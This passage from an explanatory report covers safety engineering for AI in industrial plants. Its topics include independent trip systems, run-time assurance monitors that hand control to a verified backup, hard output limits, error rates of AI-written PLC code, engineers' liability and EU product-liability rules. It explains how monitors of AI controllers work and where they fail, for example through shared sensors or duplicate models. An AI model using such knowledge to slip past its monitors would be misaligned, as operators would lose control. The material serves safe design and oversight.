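or one every 1,000 years. The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. If the alarm comes from the same AI that caused the upset, the AI may not raise it at all. The operator then earns no credit, and the figure rises to 0.01, or one accident every 100 years, although the operator is just as skilled as before.

Sharing a sensor between the AI and the trip can be nearly as bad. In the table's example, an assumed 5% of upsets begin when the shared pressure sensor sticks at a normal reading, which also disables the trip.

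| Arrangement | Accidents a year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trip and alarm both independent of the AI | 0.001 | 1,000 years |
| Alarm comes from the AI | 0.01 | 100 years |
| AI and trip share a sensor; alarm has its own | 0.006 | 170 years |
| AI, trip and alarm all share a sensor | 0.051 | 20 years |

In the last arrangement, almost all the accidents come from the sticking sensor, so adding a second sensor would help, but improving the trip program would make little difference.

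British guidance is strict about how much protection a company can credit to an operator. According to a presentation by HSE's laboratory (HSL, 2016), an operator is not an independent layer of protection when relying on the ordinary control system's sensor and alarm, or when other tasks compete for the operator's time. *Layers of protection analysis* does not by itself check for these problems, so HSE checks for them. According to HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, a company that claims an alarm and the operator's response reduce risk by more than a factor of ten must treat the whole arrangement as a safety system under IEC 61511. The operator in the example, who fails one time in ten, stays just within the simpler category.

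A worked example from the Process Improvement Institute (2026), a consultancy, applies similar reasoning to a plant that pumps liquid from storage spheres. If the level in a sphere drops too low, operators must switch to another. The analysts did not count the ordinary low-level alarm as protection, because the level reading was part of the cause. They thought a second alarm, from the safety system's own level transmitter, might count because operators would have more than 60 minutes to switch.

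A company also needs evidence for how often it assumes upsets will occur. IEC 61511 does not let it assume that an ordinary control system causes dangerous failures less than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years) unless the system meets the standard. A plant therefore can't assume zero upsets and leave out the safety trip because its AI has run perfectly for three years.

### Handing control to something simpler

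A trip usually shuts the process down, but some systems, such as aircraft, need to keep operating. In these systems, a simpler controller can take over from the AI as soon as danger approaches. Researchers named this approach the *Simplex architecture* in the 1990s, and aviation engineers now usually call it *run-time assurance*.

*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, describes how an aviation standard organises this protection. An input manager checks the incoming data, and a safety monitor tracks the aircraft, the AI or both. If the monitor detects that a limit is near, a switch disconnects the AI and connects a *recovery function*, a controller that engineers have verified. Each of these protective parts must meet the level of assurance that the AI's job would otherwise require, but the AI doesn't have to.

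The monitor must switch early enough for the recovery function to work. Take a factory cart that an AI drives at 2 metres a second, with a recovery function that simply brakes at 1 metre per second squared. If *v* is the speed, *t* the delay before braking and *a* the deceleration, the cart needs a distance of

d = vt + v²/2a

to stop. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, that is 2.4 metres. The monitor measures the distance to the nearest obstacle many times a second and applies the brakes before it falls below 2.4 metres. With a delay of half a second, it would need 3 metres.

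For more complicated machines, engineers calculate a *region of attraction*, the set of conditions from which the simple controller is guaranteed to bring the machine back to a stable state. One method is to find a quantity V that always falls while the simple controller is running, like the height of a ball settling in a bowl. If V falls everywhere inside a boundary V = c, the machine cannot cross that boundary once the simple controller takes over, so the monitor has to switch before V reaches c. The guarantee depends on how accurately the equations describe the machine.

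*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the recovery function only has to keep the system safe or make it safe again. It does not have to do the AI's job, so a brake can protect people from the cart even though it cannot deliver a parcel.

Designers also have to check what the standard calls coverage. In every condition where the AI may operate, a monitor must be able to detect misbehaviour and a recovery function must be able to deal with it. If the cart's brakes can't hold it on a steep ramp, the designers must improve the brakes or keep the cart off the ramp.

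NASA traces the standard to its own research on autonomous aircraft, and the standards body ASTM published the first version in 2017. The current version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), presents run-time assurance as an alternative to proving a complex function safe during design. Run-time assurance is also meant to reduce the need for new approval when developers update the AI, which is a major attraction because retraining a model can change its output for any input. But an updated AI may push the aircraft towards its limits more often, so someone still has to check how often the recovery function takes over.

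### Limiting what the AI can do

A simpler option is to limit the AI's commands so that even the worst one is harmless. Unlike a monitor, a fixed limit does not have to detect bad decisions. Adelard's examples are conventional software that caps an output and a physical stop that prevents a valve from opening too far.

The limits have to be safe in combination. An AI might be allowed to set a reactor's feed anywhere from 40% to 60% and its cooling anywhere from 30% to 70%. The highest feed with the lowest cooling could overheat the reactor, even though each range may look reasonable by itself. Adelard also warns that AI outputs can oscillate in response to small disturbances, so a valve could swing back and forth within its permitted range until it wears out. Limiting how fast the command may change would help.

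If there is time, a conventional program can check the AI's plan before anyone uses it, for instance by simulating it on a computer model of the plant. Frequent mistakes by the AI are then tolerable. If nine of its ten proposals for restarting a production line are unsafe and the check rejects all nine, the company loses only computing time.

### Returning to manual control

When a monitor rejects the AI, something else has to take over the work. Adelard thinks a conventional system can rarely do this, because companies tend to use AI for tasks that ordinary software can't perform. The likely replacement is a person, who may not be able to take over in time.

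The solution is to make the equipment safe automatically before a person takes over. The cart brakes automatically, and an employee can then take several minutes to find out what happened. A chemical plant might cut the feed and keep the cooling on while its operators diagnose the fault. ASTM's standard allows a person to act as the recovery function, but its coverage rule limits this to conditions where the person has enough time.

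Some systems have no state in which they can safely wait. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its recovery function must be able to land it or keep it flying until a pilot is ready to take over.

### Where do such designs work?

The best operational example of run-time assurance protects people from human error. In a 2014 upgrade, the US Air Force began fitting F-16 fighters with a system that predicts when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, then rolls the wings level and pulls up. It has saved pilots who had lost consciousness. ASTM's standard uses ground-collision avoidance as an example of run-time assurance. In this case, the pilot is the complex function that the software supervises. The system's record is good evidence that run-time assurance can work at high speed, but the ground is an unusually easy hazard to define.

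Evidence on AI controllers comes mostly from research. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built a system that runs the AI and the safety functions in two isolated parts of one computer chip. They tested it on a pendulum that must be kept upright and on a small rover with a camera and laser scanner. They found it hard to write equations covering every dangerous situation for the rover, so its monitor enforced limits such as a maximum speed and a minimum distance from obstacles. In both tests, the backup kept AI faults from making the system unsafe. Sharing a chip saves space and power, but a chip failure could disable both the AI and its backup, so a hazardous plant would probably need separate hardware.

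*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) describes a mobile robot system that can choose among several verified controllers, which gives the AI more room to operate than a single cautious controller would. The system kept the robots safe when the researchers deliberately introduced faults and when the main controller was an AI trained by imitation.

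Engineers can test a monitor much faster by introducing faults deliberately than by waiting for the AI to fail. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor catches at least 99% of a given class of faults, they would need to introduce 299 of them, and the monitor would have to catch every one. This would justify a miss rate of at most one in 100 for that class only, and would not cover faults that nobody thought to introduce.

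Other uses are still proposals. *GURU* (2026) would apply the Simplex pattern to teams of AI agents in engineering and operations, using a rules engine to determine when to rely on a validated program instead. For British nuclear plants, Adelard suggests two designs: an AI that controls equipment within hard limits, and an AI that can trip a process but has a conventional system or an operator as backup.

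### What can a simple monitor miss?

An automatic monitor has to measure something that gives warning in time, and pressure, speed and distance are ideal. But no simple program can tell that the AI has missed a crack on an X-ray, because a program that could would make the AI unnecessary. Bad maintenance plans are hard to catch for the same reason. Automatic protection therefore works best against fast physical hazards. With slow mistakes, a person has plenty of time to act but may see no sign that action is needed.

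Checking the AI's inputs helps only partly. A program can easily measure the brightness of a film but may not recognise an unfamiliar kind of weld. Monitoring the AI's confidence scores is also unreliable. Adelard advises against treating them as probabilities, since they usually come from the model whose judgement is in doubt.

Adding a second AI may not help much either. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that duplicate systems remain vulnerable to faults they share, which are common in learned components. Two models trained on the same pictures may both fail to recognise a worker in an unusual coat. A laser scanner that measures distance would not have that weakness, although it might have others. The nuclear industry has long worried about identical copies of ordinary software for a similar reason, and *GURU* cites research recommending different designs as the established defence.

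Simple monitors also tend to be too cautious. The cart's safe distance of 2.4 metres is enough for a stationary shelf. A person walking towards the cart at 1.6 metres a second would cover another 3.5 metres before it stopped, so the cart would need 5.9 metres. A monitor that can't tell people from shelves must use the larger distance for everything, and the cart may be useless in a narrow aisle. If the designers add an AI to recognise people, safety then depends on that AI.

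A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 864,000 checks a day, so if it wrongly detects danger once in a million checks, it will stop the machine about six times a week. Requiring three bad readings in a row would filter out most brief sensor errors, but it would add 0.2 seconds to the delay and would not help when steam covers the sensor for a minute. Frequent stops cost money and give staff a reason to bypass the monitor. Restarting a plant can also be hazardous.

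### Does this replace human oversight?

At the moment of danger, the safety system acts without human approval or supervision, as when a cart brakes or a relay opens. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) also wants designs in which operators can start a safety system but cannot cancel its correct action. This makes sense because a confused operator might switch off the equipment that is preventing an accident.

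The principle could create a conflict for a European designer who used AI in the safety system itself. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, overseers should be able to override an AI system or stop it safely, in proportion to the risk. A conventional trip avoids the conflict because people can overrule the AI controller without being able to disable the trip.

The opposing view is that people still exercise oversight, but before and after the system acts. Someone decided that the cart must stop within 2.4 metres, and someone else can reconsider that figure when the factory changes its brakes. Sharma and Pursiainen point out that the AI Act does not prohibit fully automated operation, and that its oversight measures can include built-in limits that the system can't override. They argue that neither full automation nor a simple human override is enough for infrastructure, because a crisis may go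 beyond what the designers expected. Adelard says oversight of highly autonomous systems may be limited to trend analysis, log reviews and audits. It recommends weighing the benefits of that autonomy against the risks, and reducing the autonomy if people need more control.

The second view is more convincing, because automatic protection depends on regular human work. Suppose the trip in the earlier calculation develops a hidden fault on average once in 50 years, and staff test it every year. A fault then stays hidden for an average of six months, so the trip is out of action about 1% of the time. If staff test it only every five years, the trip is out of action about 5% of the time, and the expected number of accidents rises from 0.001 to 0.005 a year, though operators would see no difference in the control room.

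Moving oversight to design and review gives people more time to think and lets them consult colleagues. But an engineer who sets a limit wrongly can endanger every machine that uses it, whereas an inattentive operator may miss one alarm at one plant. The limit therefore needs an independent check before use, and the people who review the logs need the authority to change it or withdraw the AI. A reviewer who finds that the cart's brakes have intervened 40 times in a month, up from two, has good reason to do so even if nobody has been hurt.

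## Who is responsible when engineers use or approve AI output?

Engineers also use AI to lay out designs, do calculations, write control programs and draft hazard analyses. The finished machine may contain no AI, so a mistake by the AI looks like any other line in a drawing or program. Under EASA's approach, such a tool may need no formal approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output, so catching mistakes depends largely on the engineer who checks and signs the work.

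### How often is AI-written control code wrong?

The best measurements concern programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the industrial computers that run individual machines. A PLC works in *scans*. In each scan it reads its sensors, runs its program and sets its outputs. Engineers can now describe a task in ordinary words and have a language model write the program.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, gave eight models 301 such tasks and compared each program's outputs with those of a reference program after every scan. When the models had one attempt, 85% of the programs compiled, meaning they were valid code, but only 75% behaved correctly. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with 84% correct. The models succeeded on 87% of tasks whose reference program had up to 20 lines, but on only 49% of those whose reference program had more than 80.

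*PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-written programs by connecting them to a simulated plant. GPT-5.5 completed 84% of the easy cases but only 24.5% of the hard ones, in which independent jobs share equipment. In the hard cases that involved positioning machinery, its programs broke a safety rule in 65% of runs, for example by moving something when an interlock should have prevented it. In the paper's illustration of one kind of fault, a program tells a gripper to close on a part, waits for a fixed time and then raises the lift. If the gripper closes slowly, the lift rises without the part.

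These error rates are for first drafts, and newer models would probably do better. Neither study tested human programmers on the same tasks, and Kim and colleagues have not compared their simulated plant with real equipment. But automatic checking did not eliminate the errors. Kim and colleagues tried four methods that generate code and then check or repair it, and found no consistent improvement. Chen and colleagues had each model write five programs and choose one using its own tests, which raised the success rate from 75% to 83%.

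Hazard analyses are harder to check than code because nobody has a complete list of the hazards to compare them with. A reviewer can judge each hazard the AI lists, but nothing in the analysis shows which ones it missed. Engineers can reduce the risk of overlooking a hazard by writing their own list before they read the AI's.

### What does an engineer's seal certify?

US states license professional engineers, who put a seal on certain plans and reports. The seal certifies that a competent engineer directed and controlled the work, a duty known as *responsible charge*, but it does not guarantee that the design is free of errors. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, an ethics opinion from the National Society of Professional Engineers, defines responsible charge as active involvement "from conception to completion". The engineer must make the engineering decisions personally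 or supervise the people who make them. Reviewing finished drawings without any part in the design is not enough, so an engineer cannot simply ask an AI for a design and check the result.

North Carolina's rules are similar. According to *Ethics Program 2026*, training material from the state's transportation department (NCDOT), engineers must have full professional knowledge of the work they certify and the authority to change or reject it. The state's licensing board, the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors, advises in its 2025 *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* that engineers keep full responsibility however much of the work the AI did. They must also keep detailed records, including the AI's inputs and outputs, to show that they were in charge.

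Most US states do not require a licence for engineers who work on their employer's products, which leaves much of manufacturing unlicensed. The person who approves an AI-written program for a metal press may therefore have no licence to lose. Canadian provinces license engineers and use seals much as US states do. In Britain most engineering work needs no licence, but the Engineering Council keeps a register of chartered engineers, who can lose that title for misconduct.

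In a position statement, NSPE (2023) argued that anyone who designs, develops or oversees AI that directly affects public safety should meet the same standards as a licensed engineer. This would include many software developers. The statement has no legal force, and NSPE represents licensed engineers, who may benefit from wider licensing.

### An ethics case about AI drafting

NSPE's opinion concerns an environmental engineer, "Engineer A", whose mentor had checked drafts until retiring. Engineer A used AI to draft a report on a groundwater contaminant and to produce plans for modifying groundwater equipment. Engineer A checked the report thoroughly against journal articles but gave the plans only a cursory look. The client found the report satisfactory, although it read as if two people had written it. The plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local rules required.

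The ethics board accepted the use of AI for the report because Engineer A knew the subject and had checked the draft as carefully as if an intern had written it. But the board judged this part of the work partly unethical because Engineer A had put the client's private information into an open AI tool without permission and had left out citations to technical sources.

The board found that Engineer A had acted unethically by sealing the plans without being in responsible charge. Again, it did not object to the use of AI itself. It thought an engineer should treat AI much like an intern, setting the limits of the task beforehand and then questioning the result until it makes sense.

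This advice is sensible, but an intern can usually explain why a safety feature is missing, and does not produce a full set of plans in minutes. It is also worrying that the client found the errors, because many clients would not know enough to spot them.

The board was less clear about whether Engineer A should have told the client about the AI. It said in its discussion that the AI had shaped the work enough to warrant disclosure, but concluded that engineers have no duty to disclose AI use unless their contract requires it, though they should consider doing so when the AI's role is significant. For safety-critical work, a duty to disclose would be better, because later reviewers could look for the kinds of mistakes AI tends to make.

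### Can review keep up with the AI?

Suppose an AI writes 400 short control programs for a new production line in an afternoon. If it makes mistakes as often as GPT-5.5 did in Chen and colleagues' tests, about 62 of the programs will be faulty. An engineer who needs 45 minutes to review each of the 400 programs will take 300 hours, or seven and a half working weeks. If the engineer catches 80% of the faults, about 12 faulty programs will remain.

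| Method | Engineer's work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full review | Read all 400 programs | Slow, and tired reviewers miss faults |
| Independent calculation | Compare each result with one from a different method | Both methods may share a misunderstanding |
| Sampling | Read 20 programs | Leaves the faults in the other 380 |
| Machine-checked proof | Write the rules that every program must obey | The rules may be wrong or incomplete |

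A sample of 20 would contain about three faulty programs, which is enough to reject the batch but doesn't identify the other programs that need repair. If a better AI got only four of 400 programs wrong, the sample would have an 81% chance of missing all four. As with the factory's unflagged parts, sampling is therefore more useful for monitoring the AI than for approving its output.

Sampling a program's behaviour has the same weakness. Chen and colleagues examined 157 faulty programs and found that checking the outputs only at every fifth scan missed 22% of them, and checking only the final scan missed 62%. Many of the errors were brief, but even a brief wrong signal can open a valve.

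An independent calculation can be a much stronger check. Suppose an AI gets one stress calculation in 50 wrong, and a second method is also wrong once in 50. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong only once in 2,500 calculations, and even then their answers will probably differ. But if one in ten of the AI's errors comes from an ambiguous specification that misleads both methods, both will be wrong about once in 420 calculations.

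Kim and colleagues found an example of such a shared mistake. An AI system had written both a program for handing over a part and the rules for checking that program. Both required the receiving device to confirm that it had the part before the gripper let go, but the device could confirm this only afterward. The program passed its checks but never handed over the part.

In a machine-checked proof, software checks every situation that a mathematical model of the program allows. It can prove, for example, that the lift never moves while the grip sensor is off. The engineer then has to review a few rules instead of 400 programs. But a proof about the sensor's signal does not help if the sensor is stuck, and a proof of the wrong rule is worthless, as the handover example shows.

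Engineers would probably do best to derive the rules from the hazard analysis before the AI writes any code. This also fits responsible charge, because the engineer sets the limits at the start. Software can then check all the programs against the rules, while engineers fully review the few that affect safety. A company that can't do this should produce less AI output. The ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026) similarly advises US engineering firms to manage their organisational capability as well as the technology.

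### When must a manufacturer pay for faulty software?

A licensing board can discipline an engineer, but an injured person usually wants compensation. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. (The original text said 9 December, but the EU corrected it in May.)

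Software counts as a product, whether it runs on a machine or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. A company that sells a machine is therefore liable if the machine's control program is defective, whether a person or an AI wrote it. A company that makes a product for its own use also counts as a manufacturer, which could include a factory that builds its own equipment.

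The directive covers death, injury and damage to private property. It does not cover property used only for work, so a factory cannot claim under it for a wrecked robot. It also excludes nuclear accidents where international conventions already govern liability.

The European Union explains in the directive's recitals that information is not a product and that the directive does not apply to services as such. An AI-drafted hazard analysis is therefore probably outside the directive, as is an engineer's advice. But a digital file that directly controls a lathe or 3D printer is a product. If a designer uses AI to design a bracket that later breaks, the designer's liability could depend on whether they supplied a file for a printer or a drawing for a person to read.

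People harmed by bad engineering advice will usually have to rely on national law and prove that someone was careless. A separate AI Liability Directive would have made evidence about AI easier to obtain in such cases, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal in February 2025. In October 2026, members of the European Parliament disagreed about reviving it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Socialists and Greens want AI companies to answer for harm as other manufacturers do. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook, but the Act relies on duties and fines and does not give injured people a right to damages.

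### What happens if evidence is missing?

The injured person normally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Someone hurt by a machine rarely has its test reports or source code, so the directive changes the procedure in several steps:

1. The claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. The court orders the company to disclose relevant evidence that it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.
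3. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
4. If the company complies but the case is still too complex to prove without excessive difficulty, the claimant has to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The court then presumes it.

The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. Courts may require the company to present evidence in an understandable form, so handing over millions of raw log entries may not be enough.

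The disclosure rule covers only evidence that a company has, so a company that never kept a log, or lawfully deleted it after the AI Act's six-month retention period, could argue that it has not refused to disclose anything. A court might still presume a defect because the missing log made the case too difficult to prove.

Deleting logs early would also be risky for the company, because it may need them to rebut a presumption against it. Injured people have three years to sue after they learn, or should have learned, of the harm, the defect and who is liable. In most cases they can start a claim up to ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A manufacturer would be wise to keep important safety records for at least ten years.

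A manufacturer can also defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Showing that nobody understands how a neural network works should not be enough for this defence. If an ordinary test would have exposed the fault, it was discoverable, even if nobody could explain it.

In *Product liability extended*, the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK) expects people to become more willing to sue. No one can yet say how strictly courts will apply the presumptions.

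### Which countries have adopted the rules?

The EU Product Liability Directive normally binds companies through national laws, which member states had to pass by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm alert, counted only three countries that had finished: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress. Germany has since passed its law, which applies from 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person may be unable to rely on the new rules against a company.

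National laws will also differ in places. Finland will not allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. Reed Smith adds that Finland and Sweden have proposed a lower threshold than "excessive difficulties" for presuming a defect, and courts may have to decide whether the directive allows that.

### Do operators take the blame?

In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued that the operator of an automated system can become a *moral crumple zone*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame for a failure despite having had little control over it, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand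 at high altitude, stalled the aircraft. Elish thought public accounts focused too much on the pilots and too little on how automation had shaped their task.

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows why the argument is difficult to settle. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one, and it disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, but the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

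However, Vasquez had been looking at a phone, and the NTSB named this failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Critics of Elish's argument can reasonably say that some operators have the time and means to prevent an accident, and that excusing all of them would remove a reason to be careful. But the driver and the company can share the blame, and the NTSB also criticised Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of drivers.

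Elish chose cases to illustrate the idea, so they do not show how often it happens. Experiments by Edmond Awad and colleagues in 2020 provide some support for the idea. When a human driver and an automated car shared control and both made mistakes, participants blamed the car less than the human.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives injured people some protection against this kind of blame-shifting. A manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes the victim because someone else's mistake contributed to the harm. The recitals give a machine user's lack of concentration as an example of behaviour that manufacturers should foresee. But an injured operator who was partly at fault may receive less, and the directive does not protect operators from prosecution or dismissal.

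Other researchers worry that nobody will be responsible. In *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software*, Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025) call this a *responsibility gap*, in which developers cannot see how a model reaches its conclusions and users cannot fully control it. They argue that at least one person must have decisive control over the outcome and understand enough to use that control.

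This is a good test for the engineer who signs AI output. Unlike a safety driver, an engineer usually has time to think and can refuse to sign. But an employer who wants 400 programs approved in a 40-hour week leaves six minutes for each. The engineer still has full professional responsibility under North Carolina's guidelines, but no longer has real control. In that case, the employer should share the blame for anything the engineer misses.

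### One accident, three companies

An integrator combines equipment from several suppliers into a working system. Suppose an integrator builds a robot cell that lifts 20 kg castings and sells it to a factory in 2027. The gripper comes from a supplier and has built-in AI software that judges whether the grip is firm. The integrator uses a language model to write the cell's control program. A casting falls and breaks a worker's foot.

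| Cause | Who is liable to the worker under the directive |
|---|---|
| The control program ignores the grip signal and lifts after a fixed wait | The integrator |
| The gripper's software reports a firm grip when there is none | The integrator and the supplier |
| The supplier followed the integrator's instruction to report a firm grip after half a second | The integrator; the supplier has a defence |
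| The factory rewrote the program without the integrator's consent | Probably the factory, if this was a substantial modification |
| The factory sent an untrained worker into the cell | Not the factory, although workplace law may apply |

If the integrator and the supplier are both liable, the worker can claim the full amount from either one. The company that pays can then try to recover a share from the other. If the supplier was a small software firm, the integrator may have waived this right by contract, but no contract can reduce what either company owes the worker.

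The liability of the company that sold the language model is less clear. Its tool is not a component of the cell, which contains only the code the tool generated. The worker could argue that the tool was itself a defective product, but courts have not yet decided such a case. A claim against the integrator would be much easier, and the integrator has the best opportunity to test the program before selling the cell.

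The factory keeps some responsibility after buying the cell from the integrator. Like the nuclear operators that ONR regulates, it has to understand the cell well enough to use it safely. It also needs a contract that covers damage to the robot and lost production, because the directive covers neither.

A factory may also want assurance that the integrator's engineers can catch the AI's mistakes. Because this ability does not show in the finished work, Bauer argues that a supplier can demonstrate it only by promising to pay if the work fails. By Bauer's account, US courts limit such payments to compensation for the loss, while English courts may allow more if the buyer has a legitimate interest to protect. The promise is also worth no more than the supplier can pay, and Bauer notes that insurers introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

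## Do these requirements speed up or slow down adoption in industry?

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems will not apply before December 2027, so nobody has yet measured their effect on adoption. The available evidence comes from statistics on AI use, surveys of obstacles to adoption, cost estimates, and experience with older rules.

### How much AI do factories use?

About 20% of EU companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier, according to Eurostat figures in Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). Among manufacturers, 10.6% used AI in 2024, up from 7% in 2021 but below the 2024 average for all companies. That is the latest year covered by the OECD's *AI in manufacturing*, the source of the manufacturing figures. The table shows what manufacturers used AI for, and one company can appear in several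 rows.

| Use of AI | Share of EU manufacturers, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Analysing written text | 4.6% |
| Generating text or speech | 3.5% |
| Any production process, including maintenance, quality control and robots | 2.8% |
| Recognising images, for inspection or other purposes | 2.7% |
| Robots, vehicles or drones that move autonomously | 1.5% |
| Safety functions | No official figure |

About 10.6% of manufacturers used AI, and only 2.8% used it in production. Eurostat's categories do not separate maintenance from quality control, and none covers safety functions. The high-risk duties probably affect only a small part of the 2.8%.

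Text tools have since spread much faster than robots. The working paper *Artificial Intelligence: what drives adoption in EU countries?* (Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey, 2026) reports that by 2025 about 20% of firms used text analysis and about 20% used text generation, averaged across countries and industries. Autonomous robots were still the least common kind of AI.

American figures show a similar pattern. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of US businesses used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share was 37%. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 52% of businesses using AI applied it to sales and marketing, while production was among the least common uses. Only about 10% of the businesses sampled responded,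 so the results could be skewed if AI users were more likely to answer.

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". It now asks about "any business function", which includes drafting emails, so growth is hard to measure. The software vendor Digit Software claimed in *AI Adoption in U.S. Manufacturing Has Quadrupled* (2026) that use had risen fourfold and that 87% of manufacturing facilities still had no AI. Part of the fourfold rise may come from the new question.

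Private surveys often report higher figures. *AI manufacturing must start with workers* (Holmes, 2026) cites a 2025 Deloitte survey in which 29% of 600 executives reported using AI or machine learning at the level of a facility or a network of facilities. The executives all worked for large companies with headquarters or operations in the United States, and large companies use more AI than small ones. The survey does not show how many of these companies let AI perform a safety function.

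### What do companies say is stopping them?

In Eurostat's 2024 survey, lack of expertise was the most common reason manufacturers gave for not using AI, as the OECD reports:

| Reason for not using AI | Share of EU manufacturers |
|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | 7.5% |
| Poor or missing data | 5.0% |
| Concern about legal consequences | 4.9% |
| Incompatible equipment or software | 4.8% |
| Data protection and privacy | 4.4% |
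| Cost | 3.9% |
| Ethical concerns | 2.0% |
| AI not useful to the company | 2.0% |

These shares add up to about 35%, and companies could give more than one reason, so at most about 35% of manufacturers gave any of them. Since 89% did not use AI, more than half of all manufacturers had no AI and gave none of these reasons. Many may never have seriously considered using it, in which case changing the rules would make little immediate difference to them.

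A survey of 247 industrial companies in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, cited by the OECD, found that the biggest obstacles to adopting AI were missing data (25%), too few AI specialists (24%) and inadequate IT infrastructure (24%). Regulation was not among the top three.

Concern about legal consequences is also ambiguous. One company may fear the cost of complying with rules, while another may be waiting for a rule that settles who is liable when a robot hurts someone. Removing rules would help the first company but not the second.

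Interviews suggest that professionals worry both about unclear requirements and about companies adopting AI too quickly. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK, mostly in software and other technology businesses. Eleven complained that there were no standards specific to trustworthy AI, and five were confused about what the AI Act would mean for them. But 13 thought companies were rushing to introduce AI without properly considering the risks, and five worried that fines were too low or not effective enough. None of the 15 was identified as working for a manufacturer, so the findings may not apply to factories.

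### How could strict rules speed up adoption?

The economist George Akerlof explained in 1970 how a market can fail when buyers cannot judge quality. Suppose half of AI inspection systems are good and worth €200,000 to a factory, and the rest are poor and worth €50,000. A factory that can't tell them apart will pay no more than the average, €125,000. If a good system costs €150,000 to build, its maker will leave the market, and only poor systems will remain. Test results that buyers can trust would let the good supplier charge enough to cover its costs.

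Most manufacturers that use AI buy it. The OECD reports that about 6% of EU manufacturers used ready-made commercial AI in 2024, while fewer than 2% developed their own. A supplier can document a system once for all its customers, but if 50 customers each had to investigate it, they would repeat much of the same work. Ten of the people McCormack and colleagues interviewed said they had to have "blind faith" in other companies' compliance, which suggests that some buyers would welcome better evidence.

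Good suppliers could publish their test results without a law, but buyers might not be able to distinguish them from flattering results published by poor suppliers. A legal duty to provide documentation helps buyers only if someone checks the documents and they show which systems are good. Lengthy documentation that every supplier can produce would raise prices without helping buyers choose.

Medical devices provide some of the best evidence that clear rules can save time. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), Ariel Stern studied approvals of high-risk devices in the United States. The first company to bring a new kind of device to the regulator waited about 7.2 months (34%) longer for approval than later companies. The novelty of the technology made little difference, but approval times fell considerably after the regulator published objective guidelines. Small firms were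 less likely to go first. The study shows that clear guidance can make a strict rule much less of an obstacle, but not that having a rule is faster than having none, because all these companies needed approval.

### What does compliance cost?

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that a supplier would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on compliance for an average high-risk system costing about €170,000. Verification could add €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to between 5% and 9% of the system's price.

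This leaves out the cost of a quality management system, which is the biggest expense for some companies. Researchers working for the Commission estimated that a company without one would need €193,000 to €330,000 to set it up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, used such figures to warn that a business with a turnover of €10 million might pay up to €400,000 to introduce one high-risk system. Some of the Commission's researchers replied that many companies already have quality management and would not have to start from nothing.

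Both sides have a point, because the cost per system depends on the company. A supplier that spends €330,000 has to recover €165,000 per system if it sells two, which is almost the price of an average system, but only €1,650 per system if it sells 200. An established machine builder can probably extend its existing quality system to cover data and models, but a start-up whose only product is a smart camera may not have a quality system to extend.

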